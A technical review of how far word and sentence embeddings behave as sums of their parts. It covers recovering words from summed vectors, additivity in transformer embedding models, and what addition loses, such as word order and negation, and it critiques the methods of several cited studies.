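For the true words, every h · vᵢ is 1, so the right-hand side is their total weight. A solution that includes any other word must reach the same h · s with at least one h · vᵢ below 1, so it needs a higher total weight. Minimizing the total weight therefore finds the true words, and if their vectors are linearly independent, it also finds their weights.

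Such an h is easier to find for related words. If their vectors all point in roughly the same direction, a vector along that direction has a high dot product with each of them and a low one with most of the dictionary. Random words share no such direction. Arora and colleagues confirmed that trained vectors meet the condition for more of the real texts than random vectors do. They consider this a partial explanation because they have not proved that training produces vectors with this property.

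It also explains only part of the result with 538,116 words, because the sums there left out half of each neighborhood, and a direction that suits "apple" suits an omitted "pear" almost as well. The exact solution at the end probably explains the rest. Recovering 90 words in this test means separating them from about 90 omitted neighbors. With 300 coordinates, the screening can keep all 180 words, and the equations then determine which ones are in the sum. If so, the test partly measures how well the method can find a compact neighborhood, and for words that are only loosely related, the number recovered should be somewhere between 20 and 90.

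The words of ordinary sentences are also easy to recover. Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings*, added the 300-dimensional vectors for the words of Wikipedia sentences of up to 25 words. Using basis pursuit with a vocabulary of two million words, they recovered every word in 99.8% of 10,000 test sentences. With random vectors and a vocabulary of that size, simple matching is estimated to work for sums of up to about 10 words.

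Even for real text, recovery depends on both the method and the vectors. Arora and colleagues found that greedy methods, which add one word at a time, often did poorly with trained vectors, as the fruit example would suggest. Khodak (2018), in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, compared several kinds of 300-dimensional vectors. GloVe and word2vec worked well only after he scaled every vector to length 1. Vectors trained by a method similar to GloVe worked best and didn't need scaling.

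### The effect of noise

In practice, the sum may contain noise, for example because one of the words is missing from the dictionary. Summers-Stay and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to sums of 300-dimensional vectors and describe their method as robust to it.

Noise makes the weights inexact, however. Any 300 linearly independent vectors can reproduce every vector in a 300-dimensional space, including the noise. Solving the equations therefore spreads the noise over all 300 candidates, and words that were not in the sum no longer get a weight of zero. If the noise is small, the words that were in the sum can still be identified by their much larger weights.

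Noise changes the recovered weights of related words more because their vectors are harder to tell apart. Suppose noise of size 0.1 points along the difference between two word vectors of length 1. If the vectors are at right angles, one weight rises by 0.07 and the other falls by the same amount. If they have a cosine of 0.95, each weight changes by 0.32. Related words are easier to find in an exact sum, but when the sum is noisy, it can be harder to tell which of two near-synonyms was added.

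Compressed sensing guarantees that the error in the recovered weights grows at most in proportion to the noise, provided that the length of W x stays close to the length of x for all sparse x. Near-synonyms violate this condition. For example, weights of 1 and −1 have a squared length of 2, but when applied to two words with a cosine of 0.95, they produce a vector with a squared length of only 0.1. Arora and colleagues therefore don't rely on this guarantee for trained vectors, and experiments are still needed to measure how much noise can be added to a sum before the words can't be recovered.

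### Using sums as sets

When recovery works, a summed vector can represent a set of words, which can be changed by adding or subtracting word vectors. Summers-Stay and colleagues also show how to combine several sets in one vector by giving each its own weight. For example, one could add the sums for sweet things, fruits and red things with weights of 1, 2 and 4. If "cherry" is then recovered with a weight of 7, it belongs to all three sets, while a word with a weight of 3 is in the sets of sweet things and fruits but not red things. This works only if the total number of different words stays within the limits for recovery.

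Weights can carry other information, such as how typical a fruit is or the probability that an unknown object is an apple, but the vector doesn't record which of these the weights stand for. Summers-Stay and colleagues also suggest using weights to number the words of a sentence, but acknowledge that sentences with similar meanings would then no longer have similar vectors.

They also tested whether a set of word vectors can help identify further members of the same category. For 3,734 categories, they measured the distance from a member's vector to the average of the other members' vectors, and to the nearest weighted average of those vectors. The mean distances were 0.94 and 0.88, which they take as a sign that the second measure is better at recognizing members. But the plain average is one of these weighted averages, so the second distance can never be larger than the first, even for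 words outside the category. To show that the second measure recognizes members better, they would also need to report how much the distance falls for non-members.

### What a recovered list leaves out

A sum of word vectors can allow the words to be recovered without representing their meaning, as the earlier example with one coordinate per word showed. Arora and colleagues compared classifiers trained on sums of 1,600-dimensional GloVe vectors with classifiers trained on word counts, which usually take 10,000 to 100,000 numbers per text. The sums gave higher accuracy on seven of eight tasks, including 84.6% compared with 80.7% for telling positive from negative sentences in film reviews. On longer film reviews, sums of random vectors approached but did not exceed the accuracy of word counts as the number of coordinates grew. Recoverability can explain why a sum does as well as word counts.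 The GloVe sums' higher accuracy probably comes from similar words having similar vectors, which lets a classifier that has learned about "excellent" also respond to "superb".

Recovery also depends on having the right dictionary. Summers-Stay and colleagues suggest placing "nashi", a kind of Asian pear, halfway between "apple" and "pear" if the dictionary lacks it. Decomposing that vector returns "apple" and "pear", which are the words used to build it but not a correct description of the fruit.

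Even with the right dictionary, a perfect method recovers only an unordered list of words, so it can't distinguish "dog chased human" from "human chased dog".

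## How closely do current models embed a phrase or sentence as the sum of its parts?

Summers-Stay and colleagues made their vectors by adding word vectors together. A model that embeds "red ball" instead produces a new vector, which need not be close to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". To measure how close it is, researchers embed a phrase and its words separately and compare the results. For whole sentences, they check whether sentences that share a feature also share a part of their vectors.

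### Adding and multiplying counts

Addition did poorly in an early test with count-based vectors. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared several rules for combining a noun's vector with a verb's, including adding and multiplying matching coordinates. They illustrated these two rules with made-up counts of how often "horse" and "run" occur near five context words.

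| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

In the product, "stable" and "gallop", which fit both words, stand out much more than in the sum. "Jockey" disappears, because a zero for a context word in either vector makes the product zero.

For the test, 49 people rated how similar pairs of short sentences were. "The fire glowed" is close in meaning to "the fire burned" but not to "the fire beamed", while "the face glowed" is close to "the face beamed" but not to "the face burned". Similarities computed by adding word vectors had a rank correlation of only .04 with the ratings. Comparing just the verbs gave .08, and multiplying the vectors gave .17. The task was hard for people too, since one person's ratings had an average correlation of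 .40 with everyone else's.

A short calculation shows why addition struggles here. If f, g and b are the vectors for "fire", "glowed" and "burned", the dot product of the two sums is

(f + g) · (f + b) = f · f + f · b + g · f + g · b.

With addition, the dot product of "fire glowed" and "fire burned" is f·f + f·b + g·f + g·b, where f, g and b are the vectors for "fire", "glowed" and "burned". The terms f·f and g·f stay the same when "beamed" replaces "burned", so both pairs look fairly similar just because both sentences contain "fire". The mean cosine was .59 for similar and dissimilar pairs alike. With multiplication, the dot product is Σ f_c² g_c b_c, summed over the context words c, so contexts typical of "fire" count most when comparing "glowed" with "burned". The mean cosines were .42 for similar pairs and .28 for dissimilar ones.

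This result is consistent with the theory of why word2vec vectors can be added. The coordinates in Mitchell and Lapata's experiment were the ratios p(c | w)/p(c). Dot products of word2vec vectors approximate the logarithms of these ratios, so adding word2vec vectors is roughly equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Adding the ratios instead gives a high value even to a context word that fits only one of the two words.

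### Compound words in recent embedding models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, ran a similar comparison on transformer models. They embedded 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", along with the two words that make up each one. They then predicted the compound's vector w from the word vectors u and v with six rules:

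- addition, u + v
- weighted addition, αu + βv, with the same two weights for all compounds
- multiplication of matching coordinates
- dilation, (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u, which stretches v in the direction of u
- ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights
- a small neural network.

The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and the actual vector for three of the rules. The last column shows how much the distribution of cosines for addition differs from that for 1,000 random pairs of compounds, with 0 meaning the two are identical.

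| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Ridge regression | Difference from random pairs (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | .852 | −.038 | .922 | .824 |
| Mistral | .854 | −.042 | .914 | .829 |
| OpenAI (large) | .609 | .001 | .767 | .819 |
| BERT | .891 | −.610 | .932 | .289 |

BERT has the highest cosine for addition but the lowest value in the last column, because its vectors for random compounds are so similar that a cosine of .891 is not unusual. In the other three models, the cosines from addition hardly overlap with those of random pairs, even though OpenAI's average is much lower than BERT's.

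The last column can't rank those three models, though. Nagar and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they describe as ranging from 0 to 1, but none of their scores exceeds .832. This suggests that they report its square root, calculated with natural logarithms, which has a maximum of √(ln 2), or about .833. If so, the three newer models score near the maximum, and so do five of the six rules in each model.

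Multiplication fails because these coordinates don't stand for context words. Rotating the space doesn't affect addition, since Q(u + v) = Qu + Qv, but it changes the products of matching coordinates. Many coordinates are also negative, and two negative values give a positive product. This could explain BERT's −.610, if a few large coordinates are negative in nearly all of its vectors.

Weighted addition and dilation gave cosines within .002 of plain addition's for every model. All three rules produce a weighted sum of u and v, differing only in the weights. Tuning the weights therefore doesn't help much, and most of what the sum misses lies outside the plane that contains u and v. When the sum is scaled to the best possible length, it misses a share 1 − cos² of the compound vector's squared length, about 27% for Google's model and 63% for OpenAI's.

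Ridge regression recovers some of this residual. It multiplies the first word's vector by one matrix and the second word's by another, so that the prediction is Au + Bv plus a constant vector. This is still a sum with one term per word, but a word's contribution can depend on its position, so "houseboat" and "boathouse" can get different vectors, which plain addition doesn't allow. Averaged over the three newer models, the cosine was .868 for ridge regression and .772 for addition.

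Some of ridge regression's advantage over addition may come from overfitting. Nagar and colleagues describe a separate test set for the neural network but not for ridge regression. With OpenAI's model, the regression fits 6,144 weights for each coordinate it predicts, using only 8,956 compounds. Ridge regression also gained most over addition with this model.

The neural network had lower cosines than ridge regression in all three newer models. Nagar and colleagues find this surprising, because a network can also learn non-linear rules. But the network has to predict up to 3,072 coordinates from a last hidden layer of only 128 units. This bottleneck may explain its lower cosines, so the comparison is weak evidence that composition in these models is linear.

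### How much of the fit is due to meaning?

Random pairs of compounds also give a baseline that is slightly too low, because an offset shared by all the vectors raises the cosines of sums more than those of single vectors. If the offset gives two random compounds a cosine of .70, a compound and the sum of two unrelated words would have a cosine of about .76. This difference is too small to account for the results for the newer models, but comparing each compound with the summed words of another compound would have been fairer and just as easy.

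The baseline also can't show whether the fit comes from meaning or from spelling. "Bookstore" contains the letters of "book" and "store", and a model that splits it into these two pieces would embed it near both words whatever it means. Nagar and colleagues' data include human ratings of how predictable each compound's meaning is from its parts, which can help separate the two explanations. If meaning were the main reason for the fit, compounds with predictable meanings should be much closer to their sums. The correlation between predictability and closeness was positive but weak, at .28 for Google's model and about .22 for Mistral's and OpenAI's. In BERT it was −.11. Even at .28, predictability accounts for only about 8% of the variance in closeness.

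Phrases made of separate words are closer to the sum of their parts than compounds are. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to get 625 phrases, including unlikely ones such as "magenta watermelon". The cosine between a phrase's vector and the sum of its words' vectors averaged .921 for Google's model, .893 for Mistral's and .703 for OpenAI's. These phrases also have simpler meanings than compounds, because a magenta watermelon is both magenta and a watermelon.

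They then compared the sum with other ways of expressing the same thing. In Google's and Mistral's models, "red" plus "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was. The sum was closer than "ball is red-colored", and closer by a wider margin than "red" or "ball" alone. In OpenAI's model, the sum was not clearly closer than the full rewordings.

It isn't surprising that the sum is closer than either of its words. If both words have a cosine of c with the phrase and a cosine of s with each other, the cosine between the sum and the phrase is

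c √(2 / (1 + s)),

which is always at least c. With c = .7 and s = .4, for example, it is .84. The more informative result is that the sum did better than some rewordings, since those contain both words and also express how they are related.

The words don't contribute equally to these phrases. In Mistral's model, the phrase was usually closer to the color than to the noun if the color was "beige", "maroon" or "magenta", but not if it was "brown", "green" or "black". Among the nouns, "watermelon" and "papaya" dominated their phrases, while "tree", "phone" and "dog" did not. The dominant words seem to be the less common ones, perhaps because they better indicate a text's topic. The rankings of the words were quite different in the other models. A rule with one fixed weight for adjectives and another for nouns can't capture these differences.

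### Do invented compounds show that architecture is responsible?

Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds by joining words that don't normally go together, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". In Mistral's model, addition predicted these slightly better than real compounds, with an average cosine of .862 compared with .854. They conclude that the additivity comes from the models' architecture, not their training data.

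The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that a model doesn't need to have seen a particular compound, but the model could still have learned from other text how to combine words or pieces of words, just as someone who has learned to add can add two numbers they have never seen together. Testing the claim would require an untrained model with the same architecture, which Nagar and colleagues didn't include. They also acknowledge they didn't analyze the role of the training data.

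Spelling is also a problem here, because a model has no information about "zoodough" apart from its letters, so we would expect its vector to be close to those of "zoo" and "dough". Real compounds can have learned meanings that make their vectors less similar to those of their parts, but the small difference in cosine suggests that this happens less than one might expect.

The comparison with BERT has a similar weakness. Nagar and colleagues suggest several reasons for its poor result, including that it reads text in both directions. But they used the vector for a special token at the start of the text, from a BERT model without the further training on sentence pairs that Reimers and Gurevych had found necessary. The other three models are embedding models, trained for comparing texts, so the difference may come from that training rather than the architecture.

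### Predicting a sentence from the concepts in it

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested sentences with a different method, which uses labels in place of word vectors. They took 2,458 sentences that people might use with a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels *location*, *theater name* and *genre*. If embeddings are additive in these concepts, the vector of this sentence should be close to

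x_location + x_theater name + x_genre,

where each x is a vector that the concept contributes to every sentence containing it.

The sentences contain 90 combinations of concepts. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination, left one combination out, and used regression to find the 47 concept vectors that best fit the other 89. They added the concept vectors for the missing combination and compared the sum with its actual average embedding. To get a baseline, they repeated the procedure 100 times with the labels shuffled among the combinations.

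They tested three models: a small version of Sentence-BERT (SBERT), an embedding model that OpenAI released in 2024, and Llama 2, a text-generating model from 2023 whose token vectors they averaged. The fourth column of the table rescales the cosine with the formula

(real − shuffled) / (1 − shuffled),

which is 0 for predictions no better than with shuffled labels and 1 for perfect predictions.

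| Model | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Rescaled gain | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | .776 | .487 | .56 | 59% |
| OpenAI (small) | .775 | .494 | .56 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | .936 | .815 | .65 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the right combination was among the five nearest only 4% to 5% of the time, so all three models are clearly additive to some extent. It is hard to say which is the most additive, because Llama 2 has the highest cosine and rescaled gain but also the smallest raw gap between real and shuffled labels and the lowest retrieval rate.

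The rescaled gain has the best justification of the cosine-based measures. Suppose the predicted and actual vectors both have length 1 and share an offset with squared length a, and the cosine between the remaining parts is ρ. Their overall cosine is then a + (1 − a)ρ. If shuffled labels predict only the offset correctly, the shuffled cosine is a, and rescaling gives exactly ρ, the cosine without the offset. A more direct approach would be to subtract the average vector of all sentences first.

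### What averaging removes

The method averages the embeddings of the sentences in each combination of labels (2,458 sentences in 90 combinations, or about 27 each on average) before testing anything. Averaging removes much of what each sentence is about. For example, Newark and Paris share the label *location*, and the average contains little of either city.

The sum of concept vectors can predict the average of many sentence vectors well even if it predicts each one poorly. Suppose the concepts account for 20% of a sentence vector's squared length, and the other 80% is unrelated between sentences. The cosine between a single sentence vector and the sum of its concept vectors is then √0.2, or about .45. Averaging 27 sentences with the same concepts leaves the concept part unchanged but divides the squared length of the rest by 27, so the cosine rises to about .93.

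Guo and colleagues also applied their method to vectors representing the film preferences of 6,040 people, averaged into 14 groups by age and gender. The predictions reached a cosine of .97. Averaging over a whole group removes most of the differences between individuals, so this result doesn't mean that one person's taste in films is the sum of their age and gender.

The method did much worse on word2vec, with an average cosine of .44, when Guo and colleagues predicted the vectors of 278 words from their roots and suffixes, as in "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily". This result is not comparable with the ones for sentences because they did not average over groups of words. Many words in their list, such as "allegorically" and "quizzically", also appear to be the only ones with their root. When the method leaves out such a word, it cannot estimate the root's vector and has to predict the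 word from its suffixes alone. The result therefore underestimates how well a root and its suffixes add up when both are known.

### Before training and between layers

Guo and colleagues tested versions of BERT from different points in its training, including an untrained one, so their study is relevant to the question of architecture.

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Rescaled gain | Right combination among the five nearest |
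|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .988 | .988 | .02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | .879 | .772 | .47 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | .955 | .915 | .47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | .954 | .909 | .49 | 48% |

The untrained model isn't additive at all by the cosine measure, and Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity emerges from training. But retrieval was as accurate for the untrained model as for the one trained for a million steps, and about ten times as accurate as with shuffled labels. The average cosine can hide this accuracy, for example if a few very poor predictions dominate it, whereas retrieval counts every combination equally.

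An untrained model can probably do this because sentences with the same concepts tend to share words. Before training, each word has a random vector, and a transformer mixes the vectors of a sentence's words fairly evenly. The result is roughly a sum of random word vectors, and to that extent Nagar and colleagues are right that architecture contributes to additivity. But this sum shows only which words occur and contains nothing about their meaning, so "film" would be no closer to "movie" than to any other word.

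The figures also don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that additivity increases steadily during training. They cite the rising cosine and falling prediction error, but the cosine also rises when the labels are shuffled. The rescaled gain changes little after the first 20,000 steps.

A similar problem affects their comparison of SBERT's layers. They report that additivity grows through the layers and then drops abruptly at the last one.

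| Layer | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Raw gap | Rescaled gain | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | .889 | .781 | .11 | .49 | 59% |
| 5 | .941 | .827 | .11 | .66 | 62% |
| 6 (last) | .776 | .487 | .29 | .56 | 59% |

The cosine falls sharply from layer 5 to layer 6, but the cosine with shuffled labels falls even more, so the raw gap between them widens from .11 to .29. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from a smaller shared offset in the last layer. But the rescaled gain also falls, from .66 to .56, and retrieval gets slightly worse, which suggests a modest decline in additivity. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layers specializing in the task the model was trained for.

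At layer 0, the model has not yet mixed information between tokens, so the average over a sentence is almost exactly an average of static token vectors, with some influence from each token's position. The sentence vector is therefore additive in its words by construction, but the method still found the right combination only 59% of the time. The failures at this layer must come from the labels, which don't determine the words of a sentence, or from having only 89 combinations to estimate 47 concept vectors, rather than from the way the model combines words.

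The last layer failed equally often, so its failures are weak evidence that it combines words non-additively. Guo and colleagues note that missing or inaccurate labels could explain some of the residuals. For instance, a theater's name may reveal where it is even if the sentence doesn't have the label *location*.

### Arithmetic on whole sentences

If word analogies extend to whole sentences, changing "man" to "woman" should add the same vector to a sentence's embedding whatever the rest of the sentence is about. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, tested this with about 4,200 pairs of sentences that differ by a small edit, such as replacing "man" with "woman" or inserting "sad". The pairs covered 60 kinds of edit, with at least 20 pairs for each.

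They combined the two vectors of each pair by subtraction, addition, multiplication or division, and had an algorithm cluster the results without knowing the edits. They then scored how well the clusters matched the 60 kinds of edit, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Averaged over seven embedding models of the time, the score was .75 for subtraction, .25 for addition, .24 for multiplication and .04 for division.

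The low score for addition is what we would expect if composition is additive. If the two sentences have the vectors r + m and r + w, where r is the part they share, subtracting the first from the second leaves w − m, which isolates the edit. Adding them gives 2r + m + w, in which the shared part dominates and hides the edit.

The subtraction results also need caution. Barančíková and Bojar point out that the sentence vectors from ELMo, one of the best models, were averages of its token vectors, and that most of the edits change a single word. When one word changes in a sentence of n words, the two averages differ by roughly the difference between the old and new word vectors, divided by n, so the test may mostly have measured word vectors. This objection applies less to LASER, a model trained for translation, which takes the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens instead of the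 average and still scored .79. The model with the highest score, .91, was trained on one of the datasets from which the test sentences came.

Some edits remained hard to tell apart in ELMo. Removing "two" from the start of a sentence produced almost the same vector difference as removing "three", and deleting "white" was hard to distinguish from deleting "black". Edits that changed the word order or punctuation didn't form compact clusters. Showing that the same edit produces similar differences across sentences is only a first step toward sentence arithmetic. A stronger test would add the average difference for an edit to the vector of a new sentence, then check whether the nearest sentence is the correctly edited one.

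## What parts of meaning does addition lose?

We can prove some of addition's losses without an experiment. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum of static word vectors, and no classifier given only that sum can tell them apart. The same is true of any two sentences that have the same words in a different order. "A red cube and a blue sphere" has the same sum as "a blue cube and a red sphere", so the sum can show that something is red but not which object. "Cheap, not good" and "good, not cheap" also have the same sum, which can show that something is negated but not which word.

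### Why no vector for "not" can reverse sentiment

The position of a sum along a sentiment direction is the total of the words' own positions. Let g, b and n be the scores of "good", "bad" and "not", with g higher than b. Then "not good" scores n + g, "not bad" scores n + b, and the difference between them is

(n + g) − (n + b) = g − b,

which is positive whatever n is. "Not good" therefore always scores higher than "not bad". If "good" is at 1 and "bad" at −1, setting n to −2 puts "not good" at −1, as we would want, but "not bad" at −3. Averaging halves both scores, and changing the threshold between positive and negative doesn't change their order. "Very" has a similar problem, since it should raise the score of "good" and lower that of "bad".

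This proof covers only linear scores. Suppose "good" is at (1, 0), "bad" at (−1, 0) and "not" at (0, 1), so that the second coordinate y counts negations. The nonlinear score x(1 − 2y) is −1 for "not good" and 1 for "not bad". So the sum can contain enough information to handle a simple negation, even though no linear score gives the right answer. But when a sentence contains several words that "not" could apply to, the order proof applies, and no function of the sum can tell which word is negated.

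Real modifiers also have less regular effects than a simple reversal. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) found that the same modifier can affect different sentiment words in different ways, so a single constant for each modifier can't reproduce its effects.

### Phrases that differ from their parts

Addition handles idioms poorly because their meaning doesn't follow from the usual meanings of their words. Suppose the vectors for "kick", "the" and "bucket" have length 1 and are at right angles, and "pail" has a cosine of 0.9 with "bucket". The sums for "kick the bucket" and "kick the pail" then have a cosine of 0.97, although only the first phrase can mean "die". *A Multivariate Model for Representing Semantic Non-compositionality* (2019) treats resistance to replacing a word with its synonym as one sign of a non-compositional phrase. Addition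 may still work for an expression like "hocus pocus", because its words, like those of "Hong Kong", rarely occur apart.

The sentiment of a phrase may not be the sum of its words' sentiments, even when the phrase is not an idiom. "Happy accident" and "failed cure" both combine a positive word with a negative one, but only the first describes something good. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018) found that in such phrases, neither the last word nor the most strongly positive or negative word predicted the phrase's sentiment well. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) handles these combinations explicitly with a grammar of 11 labels and 62 rules, whereas addition applies one rule to all of them. The labels include one for negators and several for other words that change the sentiment of what they combine with.

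Restoring word order wouldn't help with sarcasm, because "Great, another delay" has the same words in the same order whether or not the speaker means it. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) supports treating sarcasm and negation as different problems. It trained BERT on the sentiment of 155,019 phrases instead of only 8,544 whole sentences. On a set of difficult sentences, the phrase training greatly improved results for negation but worsened them for irony.

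### How a transformer can escape the proofs

Both proofs assume that each word contributes the same vector to every sentence. In a transformer, a token's vector already depends on its neighbors before the model averages anything. In simplified form, one layer computes

hᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,

where xᵢ is the token's incoming vector, V is a learned matrix, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on both tokens i and j. What "not" contributes to the vector of "good" can therefore differ from what it contributes to that of "bad". After several layers, "good" could score −1 in "not good", while "bad" scores 1 in "not bad".

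For the average of the token vectors to depend on word order, the model also needs information about position. If every token could attend to every other and the model had no information about their positions, shuffling the words would only shuffle the token vectors, and their average would stay the same. Transformers therefore usually encode each token's position. Many text-generating models also prevent tokens from attending to later ones, which makes order matter. A trained model may still use word order incorrectly.

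### Shuffling the words

One simple test is to shuffle a text and compare its embeddings before and after. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) did this for mean-pooled vectors, shuffling either intact eight-word blocks or individual words.

| Vectors | Cosine after shuffling blocks | Cosine after shuffling all words |
|---|---|---|
| T5, contextual | .906 | .729 |
| BERT, contextual | .890 | .724 |
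| T5, static | about .90 | about .90 |

The contextual vectors changed more as the shuffling became finer, while the static ones didn't. A sum doesn't depend on word order, so the cosine between the static vectors before and after shuffling should be exactly 1. It wasn't, so something besides order must have changed, perhaps how the text splits into tokens. GPT-2's averages changed less than T5's and BERT's, but that is weak evidence that GPT-2's averages don't depend on order, because its vectors are nearly parallel even for unrelated texts.

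Larger language models are sensitive to word order too. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far pairs of models agree on which sentences are close together. Agreement was .47 when both models received the same sentences, .44 when one received paraphrases, and .22 when one received the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, however, scrambling made almost no difference, as we would expect if information about order enters the token vectors gradually.

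*ReverseEOL* (2026) uses this sensitivity by combining a text's embedding with an embedding of the same text in reverse, which improved performance on standard benchmarks. The models it uses process text from left to right, so reversing the text changes which words can influence which.

A scrambled sentence is usually ungrammatical, though, so a model's vector may change just because the text is strange. A test of whether the embedding represents what the order means needs both versions to be normal sentences.

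### Who did what to whom

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates such sentences by converting a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, editing the graph, and turning it back into text. For example, swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model fails if it places the original at least as close to the altered sentence as to a real paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". The table gives the failure rates across 29 models.

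| Change | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping roles | 20.8% |
| Removing a detail | 10.3% |
| Using a more general word | 8.7% |

If the role-swapped sentence used exactly the same words as the original, sums of static vectors would give the two a cosine of 1, so they would always fail the test or at best tie. The order proof therefore does not apply to the models in most of these cases. But some paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, which made the test easier.

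*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports much worse results on a stricter test. A model receives an instruction such as "Find documents stating that signal Aurora causes response Kestrel" and has to choose between a document describing this relation and one describing its reverse. Another instruction asks for the reverse relation. Each instruction comes in two wordings, and the model passes only if it chooses correctly all four times.

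Wu and Zhang compared this test with two others. In one, the instructions name different attributes, such as teen or adult users. In the other, the instructions swap what to include and what to exclude, such as pricing information and safety warnings. The table gives the average pass rates of seven neural retrieval models, including recent ones such as Qwen3-Embedding.

| What the instruction changes | Template sentences | More natural texts | Chance |
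|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute | 98.6% | 94.3% | 25% |
| What to include and exclude | 92.3% | 67.9% | 6.25% |
| The direction of the relation | 1.5% | 8.4% | 6.25% |

The include–exclude test also keeps the vocabulary the same, so the models can connect some words with their roles, but they mostly fail to do this with relations. On the template sentences, they were right only 49% to 59% of the time, even on single choices between the two documents.

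The pass rate can fall below chance because a model may prefer one document regardless of the instruction. Wu and Zhang make this precise by splitting the difference between the two documents' scores into two parts. Let β be the preference for the first document averaged over both directions, and r the part that changes with the requested direction. The correct document's lead is r + β for one direction and r − β for the other. Both are positive only if

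r > |β|.

With β = 0.03 and r = 0.01, the leads are 0.04 and −0.02, so the model gets one direction right and the other wrong.

Wu and Zhang conclude that the main problem is a signal that points the right way but is too weak to overcome this preference. Their figures support that for the natural texts, where the signal pointed the right way but was too weak in 46% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. On the template sentences, this happened in at most 37% of cases, and r was large enough in at most 26%. In the rest, at least 37.6% of cases for every model analyzed, the signal was absent or pointed the wrong way, so the models often didn't represent the direction in a usable form.

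### What "not" does to an embedding

Negation shows a similar pattern, though current models handle it better. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One recent model gave this sentence a cosine similarity of .82 with a paraphrase and .94 with its negation. This is a problem for checking facts or finding complaints. It isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the sentence and its negation are about the same topic, which is what matters for many searches.

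On a harder benchmark, which mixes negations with opposites, a model must choose the correct paraphrase from three candidates. Eight embedding models averaged 59%, where chance is 33%, and the best model based on a large language model reached 82%. Without changing the models, Cao gave each coordinate a weight learned from only 200 examples, which raised the average of the eight to 74%. Since weights can't add information, the embeddings must already have contained more about negation than their cosines reflected. But weights learned from simple negations raised scores on this benchmark by only about 2 points, so much of the larger gain may be specific to the benchmark's sentences.

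*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" more directly, using text embeddings from a model that matches images with captions. Adding "not" shifted a concept's vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of .62. If the shifts share one common direction and are otherwise unrelated, about 62% of each shift's squared length comes from a part that is the same for every concept, and only the rest can depend on what "not" applies to. By the negation proof, the shared part can mark that a negation is present but can't reverse a linear score for some concepts and not others.

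Results from models that match sounds with text fit this explanation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that one such model produced embeddings with a similarity of .90 for two texts that mention the same sounds but negate different ones. The embeddings mainly reflected which sounds the text mentioned. Captions seldom describe what is missing, which may be why these models learn little about negation.

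Text-generating models can also respond to "not" too weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), a negation consistently shifted the probabilities toward the right answer, but often not enough to make that answer the most likely.

### Can training fix the problem?

Wu and Zhang trained Qwen3-Embedding on five types of relation, such as cause and effect or earlier and later, and tested it on a sixth. The version with 4 billion parameters passed 92.5% of the tests on template sentences, up from zero, and 70.1% on more natural texts. The version with 0.6 billion parameters passed only 35.7% and 13.5%. A single vector can therefore represent the direction of a relation, at least in a large enough model.

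Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that separating sentences that use the same words differently conflicts with grouping texts by topic. If a text's embedding must stay close to those of all its main concepts, the best position for it is roughly their sum, which ignores order. They conclude that no fixed cosine threshold can accept every paraphrase and reject every sentence that uses the same words with a different meaning. This doesn't contradict Wu and Zhang's result, because their test depends only on which of two documents scores higher, and a tiny difference is enough.

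To test the argument, Ralev and colleagues trained four encoders with and without examples of negation, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations. The extra examples lowered search quality by 8% to 9% in three small encoders and by 40% in a larger one. The geometric argument applies equally to all four, so it doesn't explain this difference. The way they built the examples may also have contributed to the drop in quality. Each paired a sentence with an exact copy of itself as the correct match, which trains a model to separate altered sentences but not to keep paraphrases together.

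*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) also found that training on negation can make ordinary search worse. But one embedding model it tested, GritLM, handled negation about as well as many models that process the query and document together. Those models don't have to fit each text into a single vector, but they are too slow to compare a query with millions of documents. Search systems therefore often use embeddings to find candidates and a second model to check them.

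### Recovering the text from its embedding

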